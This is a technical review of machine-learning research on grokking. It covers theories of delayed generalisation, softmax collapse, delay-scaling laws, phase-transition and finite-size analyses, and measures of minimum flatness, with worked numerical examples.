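The timing of the switch comes from Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. They start the weights at α times a fixed vector and apply a small weight decay λ. At first the weights shrink roughly as αe^(−λt) while keeping almost the same direction, and the network stays lazy. This phase ends when αe^(−λt) has fallen to about 1, at time

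t ≈ (1/λ) log α.

Starting with weights ten times larger therefore adds 2.3/λ to the delay, and halving the weight decay doubles the delay. Soon after this delay, the network approaches a solution whose weight norm is small for the outputs it produces. Lyu and colleagues proved that the switch becomes sharp as α grows. In one demonstration, a model had to complete a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. It matched the known entries in about ten steps, with zeros in the gaps, but found the pattern only after about a million steps.

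The proof does not guarantee that the late solution is better on new data. Lyu and colleagues constructed a task in which the early solution generalised and the late one did not, so test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly 50%. They call this "misgrokking". More training helps only if small-norm solutions generalise well on the task.

Xu and colleagues proved a delay in generalisation for linear models, the clearest counterexample to the claim that the shift from lazy to rich training is the only cause of late generalisation. The lazy-to-rich account also doesn't explain why many networks without weight decay stay stuck at the memorising solution, since nothing in the theory stops them from eventually learning new features.

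### When rounding stops the learning

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces this puzzle to computer arithmetic. In the common 32-bit number format, adding anything smaller than about 0.00000012 to 1 leaves exactly 1. The softmax converts scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose the right answer's score is 16 higher than all the others. Each of the other exponentials is then e^(−16), or 0.00000011, times the right answer's, and disappears from the sum. The computed probability is exactly 1 and the loss exactly 0, so training on this pair no longer raises the right answer's score. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

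They trained networks without weight decay on addition modulo 113 and counted the pairs affected. Test accuracy stopped improving when collapse set in. Collapse came sooner with 32-bit numbers than with 64-bit ones, for which the lead has to reach about 36. It also came sooner with less data, and with little enough data it came before any progress on unseen pairs. The amount of data may therefore explain why Power and colleagues' network, which trained on half of its table, grokked without weight decay, while Nanda and colleagues' network, which trained on only 30%, did not.

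Higher precision only postpones the problem, so Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a slower-growing function, x + 1 for positive scores and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. Networks trained on 40% of the pairs then grokked without weight decay, whereas those with the standard softmax had stayed at chance. The weight norms of the networks that grokked rose substantially as they did, which is further evidence that grokking does not need a falling norm.

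The scores grow so large because, once every training answer is right, multiplying all the scores by a constant above 1 lowers the loss without changing any answer. In many networks, enlarging the weights has this effect. After the networks had fitted their data, the updates pointed in nearly the same direction as the weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers (1 would be a perfect match). Most of each update in those layers made the network more confident and did little to improve its features.

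When Prieto and colleagues removed that part of the gradient, a transformer reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps, without weight decay and without first overfitting. Weight decay opposes the same growth, but stops it only once further growth would no longer lower the sum of the loss and the weight penalty. The researchers also removed the delay by changing the inputs. When they gave each number a random 14-bit code instead of its own input unit, the pairs became harder to memorise, and training and test accuracy rose together.

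Results with squared error only partly fit this explanation. Squared error uses no softmax, and scores that overshoot their targets increase the loss. Shallow networks trained with it grok without weight decay, as expected. But networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in the same settings, which softmax collapse cannot explain. The account is therefore best read as explaining why the usual loss so often needs weight decay, and part of the delay under that loss.

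### How long the delay lasts

Two studies from 2026 try to put numbers on the delay. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose that

delay ≈ C × (1/ηλ) × log(N₁/N₂),

where η is the learning rate (the step size), λ is the weight decay, C is a constant, and N₁ and N₂ are the squared weight norms when the network has memorised and after it has grokked.

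It relies on the same slow shrinkage as in Xu and colleagues' linear model. Once the training loss is near zero, each step mainly multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ. After t steps, the squared norm is about N₁(1 − ηλ)^(2t), so it reaches N₂ after about log(N₁/N₂)/(2ηλ) steps. In their experiments, the ratio N₁/N₂ was between 7.5 and 28.5. With ηλ at 0.001, shrinking that far would take about 1,000 to 1,700 steps. The full proof adds a matching lower limit on the delay.

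Across 293 runs, the delay scaled inversely with weight decay (R² = 0.97) and with the learning rate (R² = 0.92). In 15 runs on sparse parity, the final norm was larger than the norm at memorisation, and there was no delay, as the law implies. A forecast made at memorisation had an average error of 34.6%.

The law predicts how long grokking takes but does not guarantee that it happens. Networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent never grokked at settings where those trained with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts its step for each weight, did so reliably. The derivation also treats the network as almost linear. The paper's sufficient condition for this is met only at widths far above 2,000, and the networks had a width of 128, although the norm did decay almost exactly as the approximation predicts. A more basic limitation is that the law cannot describe grokking without weight decay,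 because the predicted delay becomes infinite as λ goes to zero.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, took the opposite route and fitted a formula to data. The sweep covered 384 configurations of a network with two hidden layers, on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Of these, 28 diverged and 59 did not grok within 150,000 steps. For the other 297, the step at which test accuracy first passed 95% followed

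T ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64),

where H is the width of the network and D is the fraction of the table in the training set. The fit has an R² of 0.732. Doubling each quantity has the following effect:

| Quantity doubled | Onset comes earlier by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Training data, D | 4.1 |
| Weight decay, λ | 1.6 |
| Learning rate, η | 1.4 |
| Width, H | 1.2 |

A network that generalises at step 20,000 when trained on 30% of the table should therefore generalise at about step 4,900 when trained on 60%. Halving the number of steps before generalisation takes about 41% more data, or a network 13 times as wide. The width exponent is the least certain, since Kataria tried only three widths. The large effect of data fits the circuit efficiency explanation, in which every extra pair makes memorising less efficient.

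Kataria's exponents for learning rate and weight decay are well short of the −1 that the delay law predicts. But Kataria's formula gives the total time to generalise, including the time spent fitting the training data, which the delay law leaves out. When Kataria raised the weight decay thirtyfold, the delay alone fell by more than a factor of ten, while the fitted formula predicts that the total time would fall by a factor of about nine. Leaving out the 59 slow or failed runs may also have brought the exponents closer to zero, because many of those runs had weak weight decay.

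Kataria also tracked weight norms in 14 runs with a clear delay. Every network's norm had fallen by the time it generalised, to a median of 42% of its value at memorisation. The speed of this fall predicted when generalisation began, but the norm at memorisation did not. These results are compatible with the delay law, which depends on the ratio of two norms and the rate of shrinkage, but 14 runs are too few to test it properly.

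### A model with an exact timetable

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a problem simple enough that each stage of learning can be calculated separately. Each of n examples has a label of +1 or −1. One input, the core feature, equals the label times a small number ε, so it predicts the label perfectly, but its signal is weak. The other d inputs are random noise. The model multiplies the core feature by a product of two weights, u × v, and gives each noise input a single weight.

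Some noise inputs match the training labels by chance, and the model quickly uses them to get most training examples right. The core feature grows slowly, because it is faint and because the gradient on u is proportional to v and the other way round. Its contribution, θ = εuv, follows an S-shaped curve. Without weight decay, and with fewer noise inputs than examples, θ rises from a starting value θ₀ to a level δ in a time of about

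1/(2ε(1 − d/n)) × log[(1 − θ₀)δ / (θ₀(1 − δ))].

With 400 examples, 360 noise inputs and ε = 0.01, the first factor is 500. θ must reach 0.83 for 95% test accuracy. This takes about 3,100 units of training time if θ starts at 0.01, and about 4,250 if it starts at 0.001. A core feature ten times stronger would cut both times to a tenth.

Weight decay lengthens the delay here, whereas it shortened it in Kataria's sweep. In this example, a λ above about 0.00017 keeps the model below 95% permanently. Using a faint feature fully requires u × v to be 100, which adds 200 to the squared weight norm, compared with roughly 9 for the noise weights that fit the training data. The generalising solution is therefore the less efficient one in Varma and colleagues' terms, yet the model still groks if weight decay is weak or absent. In general, weight decay shortens the delay only when the generalising solution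 is the more efficient one.

In the model, learning the right feature and generalising can also be separate events. When there are nearly as many noise inputs as examples, the noise weights grow so large that they still distort predictions long after θ has come close to 1. When there are more noise inputs than examples, the noise weights can fit the training labels perfectly. This leaves no error from which to learn the core feature, and test accuracy ends at chance.

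This analysis does not cover how a model finds features, because the core feature is present in the input from the start. It therefore describes the competition between two ways of fitting the data better than it describes how a transformer learns to represent numbers as angles.

### Weight norm or step size?

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark argued that networks generalise well only within a certain range of weight norms, sometimes called the Goldilocks zone. A network that starts with large weights would then generalise late because weight decay must first bring it into that range. Lyu and colleagues object that in many common networks, multiplying all the weights by a constant only rescales the output. Such a network can produce the same classifications at any norm, although the norm can still affect how training proceeds.

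Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, using a transformer that learned addition modulo 117 from 20% of the pairs. They repeatedly rescaled the weights to keep their norm roughly constant, and the network generalised quickly and consistently. Generalisation depended on the effective learning rate, which is the size of a training step relative to the size of the weights. Weight decay raises this rate by shrinking the weights, and a higher learning rate raises it directly. In a variant of the network, the researchers could start grokking at will after several hundred thousand steps of unproductive training. Raising the learning rate to 0.01 changed the hidden features and brought generalisation, while a rate of 0.001 did neither.

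If the norm is fixed, late generalisation can't depend on the norm falling into a preferred range. Circuit efficiency could still explain the delay, because the more efficient circuit yields higher scores and a lower loss at any given norm.

Lyle and colleagues also found that changing features is not always enough for a network to generalise. They added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, and again held the weight norm constant. The network then failed to generalise even at high effective learning rates. The normalisation had made the inputs to the attention layer too large, which made that layer hard to train. Letting the normalisation's scale parameters shrink restored grokking. A network can therefore leave lazy training but only move from one solution that generalises poorly to another.

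Several of the explanations are compatible when weight decay is present. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the first two. In its account, the network quickly reaches the lazy solution, then drifts slowly among the settings that fit the data, towards a smaller norm and the features of rich training. Ungrokking is consistent with this account, because with too few pairs the smallest-norm solution may be one that memorises. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, also suggests that the explanations may describe one process at different levels, though no one has yet unified them.

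Experiments that vary only weight decay cannot distinguish between these accounts, because weight decay simultaneously penalises circuits that need large weights, ends lazy training, limits the growth of the scores and raises the effective learning rate. Experiments that remove weight decay or hold the weight norm fixed show that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is necessary for grokking, and that slow feature learning is enough to delay generalisation in shallow networks. They do not yet explain why deeper networks trained on squared error without weight decay fail to generalise.

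## Whether grokking is a phase transition

The explanations so far describe slow processes that end in a steep rise in test accuracy. Many researchers call this rise a phase transition, which in physics means something stricter than a sudden change. If grokking is a phase transition in the strict sense, it has a sharp boundary between two states, and the network may have to cross a barrier to get from one to the other. Otherwise, the rise may be the steep part of a smooth curve.

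### Jumps, critical points and crossovers

When water boils at 100 °C, its density falls by a factor of about 1,600. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity an experimenter varies. Density is the order parameter, the quantity that shows which phase the system is in. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) gives the textbook definitions of two kinds of transition. In a first-order transition, such as boiling, the order parameter jumps, and the two phases can exist side by side. In a continuous (or second-order) transition, the order parameter grows smoothly from zero, starting at a sharp critical point. Iron becomes magnetic in this way as it cools through 770 °C. Near the critical point, the order parameter is proportional to the distance from that point raised to a power called the critical exponent.

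First-order transitions can show hysteresis, meaning that the system's state depends on its history. Pure water can stay liquid well below 0 °C because an ice crystal has to get past an energy barrier before it can grow. The cold liquid is metastable, which means it survives small disturbances even though ice would have lower energy.

Strictly speaking, only infinitely large systems have phase transitions. Suppose a system of size d has two possible states, and the odds of finding it in the second rather than the first are e^(dc), where c is the control parameter. Raising the chance of the second state from 10% to 90% takes a change in c of 4.4/d, which is 0.44 for d = 10 and 0.0044 for d = 1,000. The probability varies smoothly with c at every finite size but approaches a jump as d grows. A crossover may also be steep, but beyond some size it stops getting steeper.

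Finite-size scaling is the standard way to tell a phase transition from a crossover. A steep curve from one network is not enough to distinguish them, so researchers measure the same kind of system at several sizes and check whether the curves sharpen and the fluctuations grow with size, as a transition requires.

### A jump in time or a jump in the final state

Researchers use "phase transition" for two claims about grokking. One is that the network changes abruptly during training. The other is that the final state changes abruptly when the experimenter varies a setting between runs, such as the fraction of the table used for training or the strength of weight decay.

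Either claim could be true without the other. Nanda and colleagues saw test loss drop suddenly during training, although their progress measures had started to move thousands of steps earlier. For ungrokking, Varma and colleagues instead varied the amount of data and looked at each network's final state.

The definition from physics fits the final state better than the change over training time, because an experimenter can hold the temperature or the training fraction fixed until the system settles, but cannot hold time fixed. Many processes also produce steep curves over time without a phase transition, including the S-shaped growth in Gning and Dohmatob's model. Lyu and colleagues come closest to a strict result about time. They prove that the switch between early and late solutions becomes sharp as the initial weights grow without limit, with the scale of those weights serving as the equivalent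 of system size.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) calls the weight norm a "control parameter" because changing the norm changes how long the transition takes. That claim is about the length of the delay, and a system can have an adjustable delay without a phase transition.

### New wells in the distribution over weights

The best-developed theory of a jump in the final state comes from Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. They add random noise to gradient descent and let it run until the statistics of the weights stop changing. Each setting of the weights then has a fixed probability, which is higher when the loss and the weights are small. The control parameters are the amount of data, the strength of the noise and the width of the network.

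In their first model, the correct output depends on a single direction in the input, through a linear term and a smaller cubic one. The order parameter Φ is the overlap between that direction and the incoming weights of a hidden unit. The probability of a given Φ is proportional to e^(−dS(Φ)), where d is the number of input dimensions and S is a function that does not grow with d. Units are therefore most likely to have values of Φ near the low points, or wells, of S. When d is large, nearly all units are in the deepest well, even if it is only slightly deeper than the others.

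With little data or a lot of noise, S has one relevant well, at Φ = 0, and the hidden units have no preference for the right direction. Two more wells, near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1, become equally deep when

u = n²σₐ² / (σ⁴dN)

reaches about 30.2. Here n is the number of training examples, N the number of hidden units, σ² the noise strength and σₐ² a number that sets the size of the output weights. More data raises u, and more noise lowers it. In the main experiments, n was 3,000, d was 150, N was 700 and σₐ² was 8/700, so u passes 30.2 when σ² falls to 0.18. Networks trained at different noise levels began to learn the cubic term at about that point, and the change became sharper as the researchers scaled the model up.

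The units don't all move to the new wells at once. Each unit that moves reduces the remaining error that made the new wells attractive, so over a range of u the old and new wells stay equally deep, with some units in each. Rubin and colleagues compare this to water droplets that form in a vapour under compression and relieve the pressure that produced them. With still more data, all the units end up in the new wells. Individual units therefore jump, but the whole network's error starts to fall at a definite point and then decreases gradually.

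The new wells represent learned features in the sense relevant to grokking. A very wide network with fixed features would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic term, but these networks began to learn it with 3,000.

Rubin and colleagues also analysed modular addition with Gromov's two-layer network. The new wells there correspond to Gromov's cosine weights. For p = 401, they appear alongside the old well when σ² falls to about 0.227 and take over completely at about 0.175. The error falls by about 30% between those points, far less than the change from chance to near-perfect accuracy in a typical grokking run. The calculation includes the whole addition table, so there are no unseen pairs. It also adds an unusual penalty on the sixth power of the weights to make the equations solvable, although a more natural penalty gave similar results.

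The theory for the first model also averages over all possible inputs instead of using a training set, so it doesn't distinguish training data from test data. To look for a delay, the researchers trained 50 networks on only 600 examples for seven million epochs. When they reduced the width from 2,800 units to 700, the new wells appeared, and the test loss of the narrower networks dropped sharply after a long plateau. The two kinds of jump can therefore occur in the same system, but the evidence for a link between them comes from these simulations, not the theory. Zhang and colleagues have since challenged the first-order account, reporting no entropy barrier.

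### Solvable models with critical exponents

Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, treat training time as the control parameter and test error as the order parameter. Their models are finite, but they calculate the test error over infinitely many possible examples, so the error curve can have a perfectly sharp corner, as the order parameter of an infinite system can.

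The simplest model has one input. Positive examples lie above ε and negative ones below −ε, and both become exponentially rarer further from the gap. The model learns a threshold b that should lie within the gap. Without regularisation, gradient descent gives

b(t) = x̄ + (b(0) − x̄)e^(−t),

where x̄ is the average of the training inputs. If the threshold starts far too high, the training error vanishes when b falls below the lowest positive training example. The test error vanishes only when b reaches ε. The delay between the two is

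log[(ε + m − x̄) / (ε − x̄)],

where m is the distance from ε to the lowest positive training example.

In the paper's example, ε is 1, x̄ is 0.7 and there are ten positive examples. The closest of ten random examples is typically about 0.1 from the edge, which gives a delay of 0.29 time units. To produce visible grokking, Žunkovič and Ilievski moved all the training examples five units further from the gap, which lengthens the delay to about 2.9 time units. They acknowledge that their solvable models do not grok on typical training sets.

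Just before the test error reaches zero, it is proportional to the time remaining, so the critical exponent is 1. In a second model, each class fills a ball in D dimensions, and a misplaced boundary cuts a cap off each ball. The volume of a thin cap is proportional to its depth raised to the power (D + 1)/2, so the critical exponent is (D + 1)/2. Halving the time remaining divides the error by 4 in three dimensions and by about 45 in ten, so the error approaches zero more gently in higher dimensions. These models have genuine continuous transitions, in that the error is exactly zero after a definite moment, but they need not look sudden.

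The researchers then studied rule 30, which updates a row of black and white cells according to each cell and its two neighbours. They first fixed the model's features at random values and trained only a linear classifier on top. If the data crowd towards the edge of the ball, the predicted exponent falls to (D + 1 − 2ξ)/2, where ξ measures the crowding. For three sets of random features, this formula gives about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the first two predictions are fairly close to the measured exponents of about 0.85, 0.75 and 0.84.

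When the fixed features contained exactly the three relevant cells, the error instead jumped by a quarter all at once. The training and test errors jumped together, so there was no grokking delay. The same rule can therefore produce a continuous or a first-order transition, depending on the features.

Finally, Žunkovič and Ilievski trained the features as well, and these models typically did grok. For each setting, they aligned about 1,000 runs at the moment each first reached zero test error, then averaged the error across runs. The alignment guarantees that the average reaches zero at that moment, so only the shape of the approach is informative. The exponent was about 2.5 without regularisation and 0.9 with a penalty on the squared weights.

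On average, the features became much simpler just before the test error vanished, occupying fewer effective dimensions, a measure calculated from the spread of the data in the same way as effective rank. But some runs had neatly arranged features and a high test error, and others had a test error below 1% with no obvious structure in their features. A transition in test error is therefore not enough to show that a particular network has reorganised its features.

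### The finite-size test

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the strictest test so far for a jump in the final state. They trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo p and treated p as the size of the system. They used p rather than width or depth because increasing p enlarges the task without changing the network. The control parameter was the fraction of the addition table in the training set.

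Their order parameter describes the representation rather than the test accuracy. They recorded the hidden activity for a set of unseen pairs, measured its variance along each direction, and took the logarithm of the variance in the top five directions divided by the variance in all the others. The result is 0 if the top five hold half the variance and 4.6 if they hold 99%. It should rise when a network replaces diffuse activity with a few waves. Using the top three directions gave similar results, while using the top ten weakened the contrast. For each run, they averaged the measure over the end of training.

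The experiments used a coarse grid to find the boundary and a dense one to examine it more closely, with 50 random seeds for each combination of prime and fraction.

| | Coarse grid | Dense grid |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Runs | 6,500 | 3,300 |
| Fraction at which the curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
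| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| Evidence against a crossover (ΔAIC) | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest U, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The order parameter rose more steeply with the training fraction as p increased, which both a transition and a crossover could produce at these sizes. The next check used the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where m is the order parameter and the brackets mean an average over seeds. U is 2/3 if every seed gives the same result, and it falls as the results spread out. At a true transition point, U does not depend on system size, so the curves for different primes should all cross at the same fraction. They did cross close together, and the crossing point did not drift significantly with p. However, Bi and colleagues counted only the main group of crossings, and their two estimates of the boundary differ by more than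 the spread on the dense grid.

They then examined how much the final representation varied from seed to seed. For each prime, this variation peaks near the boundary. The peak should keep growing with p at a true transition and level off in a crossover. They fitted a power law for the first case and a constant multiple of 1 − e^(−bp) for the second. They compared the fits by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which combines closeness of fit with the number of parameters. Both curves have two parameters, so only closeness of fit affects the comparison. If each prime supplies one peak, the AIC differences in the table mean that the levelling-off curve had 2.4 times the squared error of the power law on the coarse grid and 16 times on the dense one.

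This is good evidence against that particular crossover, but the second comparison has only six points, and Bi and colleagues did not try other kinds of crossover. The largest prime is only 7.5 times the smallest, so a peak that levels off beyond p = 397 could look like a power law over this range.

The type of transition remains unresolved. The strongly negative value of U on the dense grid suggests a first-order transition. At such a transition, however, some seeds should end in one phase and some in the other, giving the order parameter's distribution two peaks. Bi and colleagues found only one peak, even for the two largest primes. They also tried and failed to measure critical exponents, with estimates of one exponent ranging from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which primes they compared.

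Another difficulty is the limit of 40,000 steps for every run. With 512 pairs per step and a training fraction of 0.4, that is more than 13,000 passes through the training set for p = 53 but only about 320 for p = 397. Because the delay also grows as the training fraction shrinks, some networks that seem to be on the non-generalising side may just have needed more steps. The boundary is also not universal. Nanda and colleagues' transformer grokked with p = 113 and a training fraction of 0.3, well below either estimate. Even for Bi and colleagues' own transformer, the estimated boundary was higher for subtraction (0.465) and multiplication (0.431).

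These experiments therefore support the claim that, for one network and one training budget, the final representation depends sharply on the amount of data. They do not test whether the representation jumps at a particular training step.

### Hysteresis in linear networks

A first-order transition could also explain the delay itself, if the network gets stuck in a metastable state. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, studied this possibility in networks with three layers of weights and no nonlinear steps. Each feature of the data has a strength η, and the network learns it to a strength λ. Its contribution to the loss, including weight decay of strength β, is

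½(λ − η)² + (3β/2)λ^(2/3).

The second term arises because the network builds λ as a product of three weights, each equal to λ^(1/3), and weight decay penalises their squares. As λ increases from zero, this penalty at first rises faster than the error falls. For η = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the loss is 0.320 at λ = 0, 0.326 at λ = 0.01 and 0.233 at λ = 0.56. A network that has not learned the feature would reach a lower loss by learning it, but its loss has to rise first.

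This produces hysteresis. Raising β above about 0.35 removes the better solution, so the network loses the feature. Lowering β restores the solution, but the network can stay stuck at zero. Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately trapped networks this way. With two features of strengths 0.9 and 0.8, a randomly initialised network learned both in about ten epochs. A network that had lost the weaker feature took about 5,500 epochs to recover it, and one that had lost both took more than 10,000.

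Training on small random batches adds noise, which can push a network over the barrier. Ersoy and Wiesner predicted that the logarithm of the escape time would increase linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate. This relationship follows the Arrhenius law, which describes how temperature affects the speed of chemical reactions. A linear fit across five learning rates had an R² of 0.991.

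Other numbers fit less well. The slope of the line implies a barrier of 0.15, about 50 times the 0.003 calculated for the easiest route out. The paper attributes the difference to the many other directions in weight space. Its loss formula also makes the two states equally good at β = (η/2)^(4/3), or 0.29 for the weaker feature. The trapping runs used a β of 0.32, at which the formula favours the state without that feature, so the formula does not explain why the networks left that state permanently.

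It is unclear whether this mechanism explains grokking. In the main runs, the trapped networks did badly on both training and test data. Ersoy and Wiesner produced a gap between training and test error by training on only 25 examples, again from a trapped start. After about 1,500 epochs, both errors fell abruptly and the gap nearly closed. But the network had not fitted its training data beforehand, so the run does not meet the first condition for grokking. The batch size was 64, larger than the training set, so it is also uncertain where the noise for an escape would have come from.

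Results from ordinary grokking runs don't support this mechanism as a general explanation. Weight decay creates these traps, yet some networks grok without it. In Truong and colleagues' experiments, the delay was inversely proportional to the learning rate, a much weaker dependence than the exponential one that Ersoy and Wiesner predict. Their random initialisation also avoided the traps, so the theory doesn't yet explain why ordinary training would begin in one.

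### Avalanches of gradients

*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) looks for a phase transition in the gradients. It places all the weights on an artificial graph, where any weight whose gradient is among the largest 10% passes 30% of that gradient to its neighbours. This may push the neighbours over the threshold too, causing an avalanche. The avalanche's size is the number of weights that pass on part of their gradients.

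Wang trained networks with 81 to 2,001 weights and found that the largest avalanche grew as N^D, where N is the number of weights. The exponent D was 0.90 before the networks learned the task and 1.20 afterwards, compared with 0.99 for random gradients. At these exponents, the largest avalanche in the biggest network would be about 18 times the size of that in the smallest before learning, and 47 times afterwards. Wang calls the rise of D past 1 a dimensional phase transition.

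The task was XOR, which has two binary inputs and four possible cases. Wang trained and tested the networks on all four, so training and test accuracy rose together. The experiment therefore shows abrupt learning, not grokking. Wang acknowledges this and cites a companion study that found the same change in D in a transformer that learned addition modulo 59 with a separate test set.

Even if D changes in the same way during grokking, that would not establish a phase transition. Wang reports that D changes continuously during training. Because each value of D comes from comparing networks of all sizes, it also cannot be used to test whether the change gets sharper as networks grow. D may be a useful sign that gradients have become more coordinated, but the kind of finite-size scaling Bi and colleagues used would need another order parameter.

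### What "phase-transition-like" can safely mean

For modular addition, "phase-transition-like" is a fair description of how the final representation depends on the training fraction. Within the range that Bi and colleagues tested, a small change in the fraction near the boundary has a large effect on the representation, and the transition is sharper for larger primes. The phrase should not be taken to mean that the transition is first-order, that the network has to cross a barrier, or that its features change in a single step.

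It is safer to call the rise in test accuracy during training "steep" than to call it a phase transition. The stronger claim would need runs at several values of p, each long enough to finish grokking, with the duration of the rise measured as a share of the delay. If that share kept shrinking as p grew, the rise would behave like a jump in the limit of large p. If the share levelled off, the rise would be a crossover, even if it looked sudden in a single run.

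## Four ways to measure how flat a solution is

To test whether grokking ends in a flat minimum, researchers need to measure how slowly the loss rises as the weights move. The four main measures, described below, can disagree, and one can change by a factor of 50 while the network's outputs stay exactly the same.

The smallest network that shows the problem has two weights, a and b. It multiplies its input by a to get a hidden value, then multiplies that by b to get its output, so f(x) = abx. Suppose the training set is a single example with input 1 and correct output 1, and the loss is

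L = ½(ab − 1)².

The loss is zero wherever ab = 1, for example at (a, b) = (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1). Both settings compute f(x) = x, so they do equally well on every new input. In a plot of the loss as height over a and b, both points lie on the floor of one long, curved valley.

### Curvature

The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry in row i and column j is ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ. At a minimum, a small step v in the weights raises the loss by about ½vᵀHv. Two numbers commonly summarise the matrix:

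- The largest eigenvalue gives the curvature in the steepest direction. A step of length r in that direction raises the loss by half the eigenvalue times r².
- The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of all the eigenvalues. Divided by the number of weights, it gives the average curvature over random directions.

On the valley floor of the example, the Hessian's diagonal entries are b² and a², and the other two entries are 1. Its eigenvalues are a² + b² and 0, where the zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the valley. The trace and the largest eigenvalue therefore both equal a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1).

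Renumbering the hidden units or rotating the axes of weight space changes neither number. Writing out the whole Hessian is impractical even for small networks. The one-layer transformer that Harwani (2026) trained on modular addition, in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, has about 227,000 weights, so its Hessian has over 50 billion entries. Harwani instead estimated the largest eigenvalue from 50 products of the Hessian with a single vector, each of which takes only a few times as much computation as a gradient.

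### The rescaling objection

The two points in the example illustrate an objection from Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Many networks use rectified units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying all the incoming weights of such units by a positive number α, and dividing all their outgoing weights by α, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But it divides the second derivatives of the loss by α² for the incoming weights and multiplies them by α² for the outgoing weights.

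A suitable α can therefore make the largest eigenvalue and the trace arbitrarily large, unless the Hessian is zero. For any flat solution that generalises well, there is a sharp one that generalises equally well.

Dinh and colleagues showed that the same trick works on a measure based on the worst loss within a fixed distance of the weights. In the example, moving the weights by at most 0.1 can raise the loss to about 0.011 when starting from (1, 1) and to about 0.50 when starting from (10, 0.1). From the second point, a move of 0.1 can bring b to 0, which makes the output zero.

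The objection does not show that training ends at such lopsided settings. Curvature could still correlate with test accuracy among networks trained in the same way, and Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments found such a correlation. But the objection matters in practice for grokking, because weight decay often changes the scale of the weights throughout the delay. Curvature can then change for reasons unrelated to what the network computes.

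One remedy is to measure how far each weight moves relative to its size. *ASAM* (2021) introduced this as adaptive sharpness. In the example, a 1% change in a or b has the same effect on the loss at both points. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues confirmed in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) that rescaling the weights does not change adaptive sharpness if the network's outputs stay the same.

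### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, proposed another remedy, which multiplies the curvature of one layer by the size of that layer's weights. They derived it from a theorem about how well a network tolerates changes in its features. If w is the layer's weight matrix, with one row wₛ for each of its outputs, relative flatness is

κ = Σ (wₛ · wₜ) × Tr(Hₛₜ),

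where the sum runs over all pairs of rows s and t. Hₛₜ is the block of the Hessian for the weights in those two rows, and Tr is the trace. For a layer with one output, κ is the squared weight norm times the trace of the layer's Hessian. Despite the name, low values mean flat.

In the example, the output layer has a single weight, b, and the second derivative of the loss with respect to b is a². Relative flatness, κ, is therefore a²b², which is 1 at both points. Dividing b by 10 divides b² by 100, but the matching increase in a multiplies the curvature by 100. The input layer gives the same result. For a linear model with squared error, κ is the squared weight norm times a constant, the same penalty that weight decay applies.

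Some rescalings still change relative flatness. Adding a second hidden unit to the example gives f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x. With all four weights set to 1 and the correct output changed to 2, the relative flatness κ of the output layer is (b₁² + b₂²)(a₁² + a₂²) = 4. Rescaling only the first unit, to a₁ = 10 and b₁ = 0.1, leaves the function unchanged but raises κ to 1.01 × 101, or about 102. Petzka and colleagues note this exception, which affects only the features that feed the measured layer. They remove it by first rescaling each of those features according to how much it varies across the training data.

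The cost depends on the layer and the loss. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, call the measure computationally expensive because it needs the traces of many Hessian blocks. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, avoid this in their grokking experiments with a shortcut for the last layer of a classifier. As Harwani writes it out, the shortcut is

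‖W‖² × the average of (1 − ‖p‖²)‖φ‖²,

where W holds the last layer's weights, φ is the list of features that enters it and p the list of probabilities that the network gives to the possible answers. The average runs over the training examples. This is an upper bound on κ rather than κ itself, but it needs no second derivatives.

### Basin volume

Curvature describes the immediate surroundings of one point. Basin volume instead measures how much of weight space has a low loss. For a tolerance ε, it is

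V(ε) = the volume of all weight settings in the basin with L(w) < L(w*) + ε,

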